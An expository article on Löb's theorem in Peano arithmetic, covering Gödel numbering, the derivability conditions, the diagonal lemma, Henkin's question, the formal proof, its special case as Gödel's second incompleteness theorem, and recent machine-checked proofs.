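# Löb's theorem, its special case for falsehood, and the limits of self-trust in formal systems

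## Formal theories that can talk about their own proofs

Löb's theorem is about formal theories that can express statements about their own proofs. Such a theory proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P. Löb proved this in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin had asked three years earlier. The special case where P is a contradiction is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent theory of this kind does not prove its own consistency. Both results limit how far an axiom system, or an agent that acts only on what it can prove, can trust its own proofs.

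Formal theories can talk about their own proofs through a technique that Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931. He turned statements about formulas and proofs into statements about whole numbers, which a theory of arithmetic can express. He used this to prove his first incompleteness theorem, that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic has sentences it can neither prove nor refute.

### Theories and proofs

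A formal theory consists of a language, axioms, and rules of inference for deriving new formulas from old ones. The language has exact rules for which strings of symbols count as formulas. An algorithm must be able to decide whether any given formula is an axiom and whether any given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule, and the last formula is the theorem. A machine can check a proof without using the meanings of the formulas. Finding a proof is harder. A program can check all possible lists in order and stop at the first proof of P, but if P has no proof, the program runs forever.

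"The theory proves P" means only that such a list exists, whether or not anyone has written it down.

The example throughout is Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. "First-order" means that its variables range only over numbers. Its language has a symbol for zero, a stroke ′ for the successor, or next number, symbols for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. The numerals for 1 and 2 are 0′ and 0″. The basic axioms state that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. Addition has the axioms x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, and multiplication has a similar pair. PA also has an induction axiom for every formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. There are infinitely many induction axioms, but it is routine to check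 whether a given sentence is one.

In this language, 1 + 1 = 2 is written 0′ + 0′ = 0″. The second addition axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, and the first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Replacing 0′ + 0 with 0′ then gives 0′ + 0′ = 0″. A fully formal proof has a few more lines to justify substituting terms for variables and equals for equals.

### Coding proofs as numbers

PA has no variables for formulas or proofs, so numbers must represent them. Gödel observed in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* that a formula is a finite series of signs and a proof is a finite series of formulas. He also noted that any objects can serve as the signs, and he used natural numbers.

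Panu Raatikainen describes a version of the coding in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*. Each symbol gets a number: 1 for the zero sign, 2 for the stroke, 3 for +, 5 for =, and so on. To turn a string into a single number, one takes the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, … in order, raises each to the number of the corresponding symbol, and multiplies the results. The formula 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, so the string can be recovered from its code. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², so the symbol numbers are 1 and 2 and the string is 0′.

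The sentence 0′ + 0′ = 0″ has nine symbols, numbered 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1, 2, 2, and its code is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A proof is a list of formulas, so the same method can encode the list of their codes as a single, much larger number. Any scheme works as long as coding and decoding are mechanical. The usual notation ⌜P⌝ stands for both the code of P and the numeral that names this code inside PA.

Operations on formulas now become operations on numbers. An arithmetical function takes the code of any formula to the code of its negation, and an arithmetical relation holds between three numbers exactly when the third codes the formula that follows from the formulas coded by the first two by modus ponens (the rule that takes P and P → Q to Q). The most important relation is "n codes a proof of the formula with code m". Because proof-checking is mechanical, this relation is computable, and PA can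 represent every computable relation. This means that PA has a formula Prf(y, x) such that PA proves Prf(n, m) if n codes a proof of the formula with code m, and proves ¬Prf(n, m) if it does not.

Putting "there is a y" in front of Prf(y, x) gives the provability predicate, Prov(x) = ∃y Prf(y, x), and □P abbreviates Prov(⌜P⌝). A textbook chapter, *The Unprovability of Consistency*, calls the abbreviation a little misleading because P looks like a part of □P, when only the numeral for P's code occurs there. With the coding above, the numeral in □(1 + 1 = 2) is a zero followed by about 2.3 quintillion strokes.

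Four things are now easy to run together. With 1 + 1 = 2 as P, they are:

- P, the sentence 0′ + 0′ = 0″, which concerns the sum of two small numbers.
- A proof of P, the short list of formulas above. It is an object that one can write on paper, and it is not a sentence.
- □P, a second sentence of arithmetic, according to which some number has the (very complicated) property of coding a proof of P.
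- A proof of □P, another list of formulas, far longer, which ends in □P. One way to build it is to take the code n of the proof of P, carry out inside PA the calculation that establishes Prf(n, ⌜P⌝), and conclude that some such number exists.

The box can also precede a false sentence. The sentence □(1 + 1 = 3) is a meaningful claim about numbers, and it is false if PA does not prove that 1 + 1 = 3.

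### The derivability conditions

The proof of Löb's theorem needs almost none of this machinery directly. It uses three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. For all sentences P and Q:

1. Necessitation: if PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
2. Distribution: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. Internal necessitation: PA proves □P → □□P.

Necessitation is the rule that if PA proves P, then PA also proves □P, as in the example of 1 + 1 = 2 above. A proof of P has some code n, and PA can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of P, so □P follows. The rule applies only to theorems. It does not imply that PA proves P → □P for every sentence P, which is the much stronger claim that if P is true, then P is provable.

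Distribution holds because a proof of P → Q, followed by a proof of P and then Q as the last line, is a proof of Q. PA can show that this always works. Together with necessitation, distribution implies that whenever PA proves P → Q, it also proves □P → □Q. Later arguments use this shortcut constantly.

Internal necessitation takes the most work to prove, because it requires carrying out the argument for necessitation within PA. Outside PA, we have a particular number n that codes a proof of P, and a calculation that terminates. Inside PA, we can assume only that some number codes a proof of P, and PA must derive from this that another number codes a proof of □P. To do so, PA has to prove a general fact about its own ability to verify calculations. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) describes this by saying that PA "re-represents" its own proof verifier. *The Unprovability of Consistency*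 estimates that the full proof would take about a dozen pages and omits it.

Löb's own derivation takes only a few lines, but it builds on earlier work. His paper lists five conditions, four of which come from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. One of these four says that the theory proves the following statement: if a computable function f of the kind they consider takes the value 0 at x, then "f(x) = 0" is provable in the theory. Löb noticed that □P has the form "for some x, f(x) = 0", so internal necessitation follows from this condition. Keeping only the conditions that the proof of his theorem uses gives the modern trio.

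The details are laborious enough that people still use computers to check them. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, Bailitis (2024) built a provability predicate in a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof. He proved necessitation and distribution for it but left internal necessitation as future work. For a machine-checked proof of Löb's theorem, he used a different predicate, which Lawrence Paulson had already verified. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) reported machine-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems in the proof assistant Lean 4.

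Formulas that do not express provability can also satisfy the three conditions. For example, "x codes a sentence" satisfies them all, because P, Q and everything built from them are sentences. So any theorem that rests on the conditions alone holds for this formula too. Prov is interesting because, in addition, Prov(⌜P⌝) is true exactly when P has a proof.

### The diagonal lemma

The remaining tool produces sentences that refer, in a roundabout way, to themselves. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that PA proves

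D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Its proof relies on substituting the numeral for a formula's code into the formula itself. For example, if the variable x has symbol number 11, as in Raatikainen's scheme, the formula x = 0 has code 2¹¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,488,320. Replacing x with the numeral for that number gives the sentence 2,488,320 = 0, which is false but well formed. This operation is mechanical, so PA has a formula S(x, y, z) which expresses that z is the code of the result of substituting the numeral for y into the formula with code x.

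The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the construction in full. Given A, let B(x) be the formula

∃y [A(y) ∧ S(x, x, y)],

which means "the result of feeding formula number x its own code has property A". B(x) has a code of its own; call it k. Now feed B its own code, and let D be the sentence B(k). Written out, D is ∃y [A(y) ∧ S(k, k, y)]. Which y satisfies S(k, k, y)? Only the code of what one gets by putting the numeral for k into formula number k. Formula number k is B(x), so what one gets is B(k), and that is D. PA can verify this calculation, and therefore proves that D holds exactly when ⌜D⌝ has property A.

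Applying the lemma to the formula ¬Prov(x) yields a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. People gloss G as "I am not provable". Gödel used it to prove his first incompleteness theorem. In a footnote he addressed the suspicion of circularity by explaining that the sentence first asserts the unprovability of one definite formula, which only afterwards turns out, "in some way by accident", to be the sentence itself. The gloss is somewhat stronger than what the lemma establishes. PA proves that G and ¬□G have the same truth value, which does not make them the same sentence or give them the same meaning. The proofs need only the equivalence. Löb's proof applies the lemma to a different formula, Prov(x) → P.

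### Consistency, soundness and nonstandard numbers

Let ⊥, read "falsehood", be the sentence 0 = 1, though any other sentence that the theory refutes would work. A theory T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so T is consistent exactly when it never proves both a sentence and its negation, or equivalently, when there is at least one sentence it does not prove.

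Consistency is a fact about which proofs exist. The arithmetic sentence Con(T) expresses the consistency of T. It is defined as ¬□⊥, where □ stands for provability in T, and it means that no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1. Con(T) is true exactly when T is consistent. Whether T proves Con(T) is a separate question, just as □P is distinct from a proof of □P.

A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, the theory whose only axiom is 0″ = 0 is unsound, because 0″ is 2 in the natural numbers. It is still consistent, because the axiom holds in a structure with just two different objects, 0 and 1, each the successor of the other, so the theory cannot prove 0 = 1.

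A limited kind of soundness, called 1-consistency, is often enough for theories that can express statements about proofs. A theory is 1-consistent if, roughly, it proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with property R", where a mechanical check can settle whether any given number has R. Sentences of the form □P are of this kind, so if T is 1-consistent and proves □P, then P really does have a proof in T. Someone reasoning about T from outside can draw that conclusion, but it does not follow that T proves the implication □P → P. Bailitis stresses this difference, which makes Löb's theorem look so odd at first sight.

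A consistent theory can prove □P even when P has no proof, because its axioms do not exclude elements other than the natural numbers. A model of PA is any collection of objects, with a zero, a successor operation, an addition and a multiplication, in which all of PA's axioms hold. The natural numbers form the standard model. There are also nonstandard models, which contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus further elements that come after all of these. No set of first-order axioms for arithmetic can rule out such elements.

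The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes an example that uses Gödel's sentence G. Assume that PA is consistent. By the first incompleteness theorem PA does not prove G, and in first-order logic a sentence that does not follow from the axioms is false in at least one of their models. PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, so □G is true in such a model, which means that some element e satisfies Prf(e, ⌜G⌝). For each ordinary number, PA proves that it does not code a proof of G, so e is nonstandard, and no finite list of formulas corresponds to it. When logicians say loosely that a theory "thinks" there is a proof, they mean that □P holds in the theory's models, and in an unsound theory it may hold only because of an element like e. Since □G is true and G is false in this model, PA does not prove □G → G, even though the implication is true of the natural numbers.

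## Löb's theorem and its proof

The implication □G → G is true of the natural numbers, but PA does not prove it. Löb's theorem determines when PA proves an implication of this form. The theorem grew out of a question about a sentence closely related to G.

### Henkin's question

Applying the diagonal lemma to Prov(x), rather than to ¬Prov(x) as for G, gives a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H. H is usually read as "I am provable". In June 1952, Leon Henkin described such a sentence in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, as a formula with code q which expresses that the formula with code q is provable. He asked whether it is provable or independent, meaning neither provable nor refutable.

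If PA proved G, it would prove □G by necessitation and ¬□G by the equivalence, so G has no proof if PA is consistent. No similar argument settles whether H has a proof. Since H is equivalent to □H, it is true if it has a proof and false if it has none, and neither case leads to a contradiction. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), suggest that Henkin did not ask whether H is refutable because he had probably excluded this already. If PA proved ¬H, it would also prove ¬□H, and so prove that some sentence has no proof. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

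Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. He required only that the theory prove this formula for the codes of exactly the provable sentences. Henkin himself suggested some simple examples that show how much freedom this leaves. Take a term q whose value is the code of the sentence "q ≠ q, and the sentence with code q is provable". Let the new predicate be "x ≠ q, and the sentence with code x is provable". Applying this predicate to q gives the sentence with code q, so it fits Henkin's description. PA refutes this sentence, because q = q. The new predicate still meets Kreisel's requirement, since it differs from Prov only at q, and PA, if consistent, does not prove the sentence with code q. Replacing "x ≠ q, and" with "x = q, or" throughout gives a sentence that PA proves, again because q = q.

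In a review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that "x is provable or equal to q" is a different proposition from "x is provable", even if both hold of the same numbers. He wanted an answer for the standard formula, ∃y Prf(y, x). Löb showed in 1955 that H is provable. The first version of his paper dealt only with Henkin's problem, and the referee suggested the more general result that now carries Löb's name. Halbach and Visser report that Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

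The general result applies to PA and to any other theory T that has the diagonal lemma and a predicate satisfying the three derivability conditions:

**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. PA proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H. The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves P also proves "if X, then P" for any X.

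Predicates such as "x codes a sentence" also satisfy Löb's conditions, but Halbach and Visser explain that this is not a problem for his result. Löb proved that all sentences of Henkin's kind are provable, so he only needed conditions that every reasonable provability predicate satisfies. Kreisel's answer needed a requirement strict enough that every formula meeting it expresses provability.

### Curry's paradox

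The proof closely follows a fallacious argument that Santa Claus exists, a version of Curry's paradox. *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses this argument to introduce the proof.

Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that S is true. Then what S states holds, so if S is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we supposed that S is true, Santa Claus exists. We have now shown, without assuming that S is true, that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. This is what S states, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

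The argument works for any other conclusion. Löb included a version at the end of his paper, again at the referee's suggestion, and remarked that it does not use the word "not". It can therefore be used to test formal systems that have no symbol for negation for inconsistency.

Under the supposition, the argument goes from "S is true" to S. Later, once it has established S, it goes from S to "S is true". If we replace "true" with "provable in PA", necessitation allows the second step, from an established sentence to its provability. The first step is the problem, because it requires □S → S, and PA does not prove every implication of this form. Löb's proof needs only one such implication, □P → P, which is the hypothesis of the theorem.

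### The proof

Assume that PA proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula Prov(x) → P, gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → P ("if L is provable, then P"). Every line below is a theorem of PA.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → P) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Line 2, necessitation |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → P) | Line 3, distribution |
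| 5 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Line 4, distribution |
| 6 | □L → □□L | Internal necessitation |
| 7 | □L → □P | Lines 5 and 6 |
| **8** | **□P → P** | **The hypothesis** |
| 9 | □L → P | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | Lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □L | Line 10, necessitation |
| 12 | P | Lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 do not use the hypothesis and hold for every sentence P. Löb obtained line 7 by first showing, from outside PA, that if L has a proof, then so does P. Given a proof of L, line 2 yields a proof of □L → P. Necessitation turns the proof of L into a proof of □L, and modus ponens then gives P. Line 7 comes from carrying out the same argument inside PA, which requires internal necessitation in place of necessitation.

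At the corresponding point in the Santa Claus argument, we had already concluded that Santa Claus exists, but here we have only the weaker conclusion □P. The hypothesis, used only at line 8, lets us remove the box. The rest of the proof parallels the paradox. Line 9 is equivalent to L, so PA proves L and therefore also proves □L. Lines 9 and 11 then give P.

If the proof used "true" in place of "provable", line 8 would be "If P is true, then P", which holds for every P. The argument would then prove every sentence, including that Santa Claus exists. With "provable", line 8 is a substantial assumption, and a consistent theory does not prove it when P is refutable. The paradox therefore becomes a conditional result about which implications a theory can prove.

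This also explains why the original paradox does not arise inside PA. Suppose a formula W(x) expressed truth, meaning that PA proved W(⌜P⌝) ↔ P for every sentence P. As *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows, W would satisfy the three derivability conditions. PA would also prove W(⌜P⌝) → P for every P, so by Löb's theorem it would prove every P. So if PA is consistent, it has no such formula, and nobody can write the Santa Claus sentence in its language. This is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable.

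### The formalized theorem

Löb's theorem is a statement about PA: if one proof exists, then so does another. Its formalized version is a sentence of arithmetic that PA itself proves, for every P:

□(□P → P) → □P.

One way to prove this is to repeat the proof of Löb's theorem inside PA. Halbach and Visser give a shorter derivation, which applies Löb's theorem to the formalized version itself. Let Q be the sentence □(□P → P) → □P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q if it proves □Q → Q. To prove □Q → Q inside PA, we assume □Q and □(□P → P) and need to derive □P.

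1. Internal necessitation, applied to □(□P → P), gives □□(□P → P).
2. Distribution, applied to □Q, gives □□(□P → P) → □□P. With step 1, this yields □□P.
3. Distribution, applied to □(□P → P), gives □□P → □P. With step 2, this yields □P.

So PA proves □Q → Q, and therefore Q.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from the formalized version. If PA proves □P → P, then by necessitation it proves □(□P → P). The formalized version gives □P, and the hypothesis gives P.

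The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* also credits Löb with the formalized version, but his four-page paper states only the theorem about what is provable. According to the encyclopedia, the formula first appeared as a principle of modal logic in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic. It later became the characteristic axiom of GL, the modal logic of provability.

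### Three instances

Let P be 1 + 1 = 2. PA proves P, so it also proves □P → P by propositional logic alone. This implication provides no evidence that PA's proofs are reliable, because its derivation never uses □P. By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves □S → S for a sentence S, it also proves S, so it could derive the implication in the same trivial way.

**A refutable sentence.** *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky 2020), an illustrated version of the proof, uses the sentence 1 + 2 = 5. If PA could prove that its proofs of simple sums are correct, it would prove "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 1 + 2 = 5. Since it also proves 1 + 2 ≠ 5, it would be inconsistent.

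This is surprising because the implication looks easy to prove. PA proves that 1 + 2 is not 5, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove that 1 + 2 is 5. The implication then has a false antecedent, which makes it true. Someone reasoning about PA from outside can assume that PA is consistent, but PA does not prove this.

**An open conjecture.** The Riemann hypothesis is an unproved conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers, and it is equivalent to a sentence R in the language of arithmetic. Many mathematicians would say that they do not know whether R is true but would accept it if someone proved it in PA. This amounts to accepting □R → R while leaving R open. PA, however, can prove □R → R only if it also proves R, because the twelve lines above turn any proof of □R → R into a proof of R. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Goldbach's conjecture, that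 every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

The same holds for ¬R, so if PA can neither prove nor refute R, it proves neither □R → R nor □¬R → ¬R. The mathematicians' attitude can still be reasonable, because they may rely on more than the axioms of PA. Standard set theory, for example, proves that PA is sound, so it proves □R → R, where □ still stands for provability in PA.

### A false proof that 2 = 1

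Yudkowsky published the cartoon with a blog post, also titled *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which ends with a puzzle. The puzzle uses the deduction theorem, a standard result about first-order logic: if a theory T with an added axiom A proves B, then T alone proves A → B. The argument goes as follows.

1. By Löb's theorem, whenever we have □P → P, we can prove P.
2. So by the deduction theorem, (□P → P) → P.
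3. By propositional logic, (X → Y) → Y implies ¬X → Y. So ¬□P → P, which means that every unprovable sentence is true.
4. There is no proof that 2 = 1. Therefore 2 = 1.

The argument goes wrong before step 4. If P is 2 = 1, the formula ¬□P → P is equivalent to □P, so step 3 already implies that PA proves 2 = 1. This is false if PA is consistent, whether or not PA can prove its own consistency. Several readers blamed step 4 instead, correctly noting that nobody can prove in PA that 2 = 1 has no proof.

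The mistake is in passing from step 1 to step 2. Löb's theorem applies only when PA itself proves □P → P. The deduction theorem requires a proof of P in PA with □P → P added as an axiom, and in general there is no such proof. For example, if P is 2 = 1, the new axiom is equivalent to Con(PA). If PA is consistent, this axiom is true of the natural numbers, so the extended theory has only true axioms and does not prove 2 = 1.

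Yudkowsky wanted to know specifically which step in the proof of Löb's theorem fails when □P → P is an added axiom. He accepted the answer that it is step 8 of the cartoon, which corresponds to line 11 in the table above. Line 10 now establishes L only with the help of the added axiom. Necessitation applies only to theorems of PA, so it does not give □L, and the proof stops there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general rule for modal logic that one may put a box in front of a derived formula only if the derivation uses no assumptions.

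Changing the meaning of the box does not repair the proof. Let ■ stand for provability in PA together with the new axiom, and construct L with ■ in place of □. Necessitation then works at line 11, but the proof fails earlier. Line 7 becomes ■L → ■P, and the next step needs ■P → P. The added axiom is still □P → P, which covers proofs in PA alone and not proofs that use the axiom itself.

The formalized theorem, □(□P → P) → □P, is the closest correct statement to step 2. When P is 2 = 1, it means that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 2 = 1, and no contradiction follows.

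### Machine-checked proofs

The twelve lines of the proof are easy to check by hand, given the three derivability conditions. Most of the work in a machine-checked proof is constructing a provability predicate and proving that it satisfies the conditions. Bailitis left one of them, internal necessitation, open for his own predicate.

In September 2026, Saitou and Noguchi reported a Lean 4 development that includes all three conditions. They first proved Löb's theorem and its formalized version for any predicate that satisfies the conditions, in any theory with the diagonal lemma. For arithmetic, they then constructed a standard provability predicate, verified that it satisfies the conditions, and proved the diagonal lemma.

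Their construction covers theories in the language of arithmetic that include IΣ₁ and whose axioms can be defined by a suitably simple formula. IΣ₁ has the basic laws of addition, multiplication and order, but it allows induction only for formulas of roughly the form "there is a number with property R", where R is mechanically checkable. PA allows induction for all formulas, so the construction covers it too. Although IΣ₁ is much weaker than PA, it proves the formalized version of Löb's theorem for PA, □(□P → P) → □P, where □ stands for provability in PA.

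Saitou and Noguchi verified internal necessitation in a proof assistant by showing that the required statements hold in every model of IΣ₁. By the completeness theorem for first-order logic, a sentence that holds in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory, so the required derivations exist even though nobody has written them down. Saitou and Noguchi judged it impractical to write out the derivations directly within arithmetic, which in a proof assistant means working with one formal system inside another.

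Paulson had given a complete machine-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem, but his theory was about hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members are also finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. O'Connor had worked with arithmetic but took several facts needed for the theorem as axioms. Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier machine-checked proof of the incompleteness theorems that stays entirely within arithmetic. Their Lean predicate is separate from the one Bailitis built in Coq, and it comes with a proof of internal necessitation for a predicate about numbers, which his lacked. They finished their proof of the second incompleteness theorem in September 2024, two years before the report, and state that the code contained no AI-generated material at that point.

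## Löb's theorem applied to falsehood

Löb's theorem holds for every sentence P, including sentences that the theory T refutes. If P is ⊥, the hypothesis □P → P becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to the consistency sentence Con(T), defined as ¬□⊥. Many textbooks treat ¬A as an abbreviation for A → ⊥, which makes the two the same sentence. If negation is a basic symbol and ⊥ is 0 = 1, they are different strings, but T proves them equivalent because it refutes 0 = 1.

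For P = ⊥, Löb's theorem therefore becomes: if T proves Con(T), then T proves ⊥. The usual formulation is the contrapositive.

**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** If T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

As before, T can be PA or any other theory to which Löb's theorem applies.

The special case is 24 years older than the general theorem. Gödel stated it in the short last section of his 1931 paper and only outlined a proof. Hilbert and Bernays later proved it rigorously, as Saitou and Noguchi note. The Logic Matters blog post *Gödel's Theorems (and logicisms) revisited* reports that the historian of logic Jan von Plato concluded that Gödel "was unable to prove the second theorem to his satisfaction". Von Plato also concluded that Gödel was not entirely candid with the mathematician John von Neumann, who had found the theorem independently and might have published it first.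 The blog's author agrees that the evidence supports this.

### Gödel's sentence in Löb's proof

The twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem becomes a proof of the second incompleteness theorem when ⊥ replaces P. The main lines are:

| Line | General proof | With ⊥ for P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | G ↔ ¬□G |
| 7 | □L → □P | □G → □⊥ |
| 8 | □P → P (hypothesis) | Con(T) (hypothesis) |
| 9 | □L → P | ¬□G |
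| 10 | L | G |
| 11 | □L | □G |
| 12 | P | ⊥ |

In line 1, L is now equivalent to □L → ⊥, which is the same as ¬□L. This is the defining property of Gödel's sentence G, so Löb's sentence L generalizes G.

Line 7 is the main step in Gödel's outline. In proving the first incompleteness theorem, he had shown from outside T that if T is consistent, T does not prove G. That argument is elementary, and he expected that it could be carried out inside T. T would then prove Con(T) → ¬□G, the contrapositive of line 7. *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that there is no need to formalize the whole proof of the first theorem, because line 7 follows from the three derivability conditions.

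If T also proves Con(T), then it proves ¬□G and therefore G, by line 1. But T cannot prove G if it is consistent.

This proof requires a theory with some induction. Robinson arithmetic has basic axioms for the successor, addition and multiplication but no induction axioms, and according to the same chapter it does not prove line 7. The theory IΣ₁ from the previous section has enough induction.

### Gödel's sentence is equivalent to consistency

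Line 7 also has a converse. Everything follows from ⊥, so T proves ⊥ → G, and by necessitation and distribution it proves □⊥ → □G. Together with line 7 this gives □G ↔ □⊥. Negating both sides gives ¬□G ↔ Con(T), and since G is equivalent to ¬□G, T proves

G ↔ Con(T).

In his notes *Provability Logic*, Benjamin Church (2022) concludes that all Gödel sentences of a theory are provably equivalent. Any sentence equivalent to its own unprovability in T, however it is constructed, is equivalent to Con(T). Con(T) concerns only proofs of 0 = 1 and does not refer to itself, even indirectly.

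Since ¬G is equivalent to □⊥, T refutes G exactly when it proves □⊥, the statement that T is inconsistent. If T is 1-consistent, it cannot prove □⊥, because □⊥ would then be true and T would be inconsistent. Saitou and Noguchi include this in their machine-checked result that a 1-consistent T proves neither Con(T) nor ¬Con(T).

### The formalized version

Putting ⊥ for P in the formalized version of Löb's theorem, □(□P → P) → □P, gives □Con(T) → □⊥. The contrapositive is

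Con(T) → ¬□Con(T),

so T proves that if T is consistent, then T does not prove its own consistency. In other words, T proves the second incompleteness theorem about itself. It proves only the implication, however. To conclude ¬□Con(T), it would also need Con(T), which it does not prove if it is consistent. Someone who knows from outside that T is consistent can take this last step.

The reverse implication, ¬□Con(T) → Con(T), is easier. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including Con(T), and T can prove this. Hence T proves Con(T) ↔ ¬□Con(T). This equivalence defines a Gödel sentence, so Con(T) is one, although its definition does not use the diagonal lemma.

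For any sentence A, T proves □⊥ → □A, so it also proves ¬□A → Con(T). If T proved that any particular sentence has no proof in T, it would therefore prove Con(T) and be inconsistent. For example, if PA is consistent, it does not prove that 1 + 1 = 3 has no proof in PA. PA refutes 1 + 1 = 3 in a few lines, but the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 has no proof is about all possible proofs and implies that PA is consistent.

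### Recovering Löb's theorem from the special case

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem in one step. An argument usually attributed to Saul Kripke derives Löb's theorem from the second incompleteness theorem. The argument is not circular, because the incompleteness theorem can be proved using the Gödel sentence G, without Löb's theorem.

Suppose that T proves □P → P. Let U be T + ¬P, the theory T with the additional axiom ¬P. As before, □ stands for provability in T.

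1. T proves the contrapositive, ¬P → ¬□P. Since ¬P is an axiom of U, U proves ¬□P. So U proves that T does not prove P.
2. U is inconsistent exactly when T proves P. If U proves ⊥, the deduction theorem gives a proof of ¬P → ⊥ in T, and P follows. Conversely, if T proves P, then U proves both P and ¬P.
3. Step 2 describes how to turn one proof into another, and T can prove that the method always works. So T proves that Con(U) is equivalent to ¬□P, and U proves this too.
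4. By steps 1 and 3, U proves Con(U).
5. By the second incompleteness theorem, applied to U, U is inconsistent.
6. By step 2, T proves P.

Suppose that PA could prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". Now add to PA the axiom that the conjecture is false. The extended theory proves that PA does not prove the conjecture, since otherwise the conjecture would be true. But if PA does not prove the conjecture, adding its negation to PA cannot produce a contradiction. The extended theory therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves the conjecture.

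In *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, Sevilla Molina gives a shorter version that omits step 3. He concludes that U is inconsistent because it refutes P and proves ¬□P. This does not follow directly, because □ stands for provability in T, and the second incompleteness theorem only prevents U from proving its own consistency. For example, the theory PA + Con(PA) refutes ⊥ and proves that PA does not prove ⊥, yet it is consistent if PA is sound. Step 3 completes the argument by showing that ¬□P is equivalent to Con(U) for this particular U.

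Different sentences P require different theories U. The second incompleteness theorem for PA gives Löb's theorem for PA only when P is ⊥ or another sentence that PA refutes. For Goldbach's conjecture, we need the second incompleteness theorem for PA plus the negation of the conjecture. In *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, a 2012 discussion on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Craig Smorynski states that Löb's theorem for T is equivalent to the second incompleteness theorem for all finite extensions of T. A finite extension adds finitely many axioms, which we can join with "and" into a single axiom A.

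Löb's theorem gives the result for the extensions as follows. Suppose T + A proves its own consistency. By the reasoning in step 3, T proves that the consistency of T + A is equivalent to ¬□¬A. So T proves A → ¬□¬A, and therefore □¬A → ¬A. By Löb's theorem, T proves ¬A, which makes T + A inconsistent.

In this sense the special case implies the full theorem, provided it holds for every theory T + ¬P and not just for T.

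The two proofs also use essentially the same self-referential sentence. Let G′ be a Gödel sentence for U, and let L be the sentence ¬P → G′. By the deduction theorem, U proves G′ exactly when T proves L, and T can prove this equivalence. Under the assumption ¬P, G′ is equivalent to "U does not prove G′", and so to ¬□L. Hence T proves that L is equivalent to ¬P → ¬□L. This is the contrapositive of □L → P, so T proves L ↔ (□L → P), which is line 1 of Löb's proof.

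Kripke may not have been the first to find the argument. In the same mailing-list discussion, John Kadvany reported that the logician George Boolos credited a conversation with Kripke, who was "perhaps the first" to notice it. Aatu Koskensilta credited Georg Kreisel, as did Torkel Franzén in his book *Inexhaustibility*. Smorynski recalled that he rediscovered the proof at a conference in about 1974, and that Dana Scott told him it was an old result of Kreisel's. When Smorynski wrote to Kreisel, Kreisel denied ever having seen it. Smorynski thought Scott might have meant Kripke.

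### A consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency

If PA is consistent, then so is PA + □⊥, the theory obtained by adding an axiom equivalent to the negation of Con(PA). Suppose PA + □⊥ proves ⊥. By the deduction theorem, PA then proves □⊥ → ⊥, which is Con(PA), so PA is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem.

PA + □⊥ has an axiom stating that PA is inconsistent. It also proves its own inconsistency, because every proof in PA is a proof in PA + □⊥, and the theory can prove this. So if PA is consistent, PA + □⊥ is a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency.

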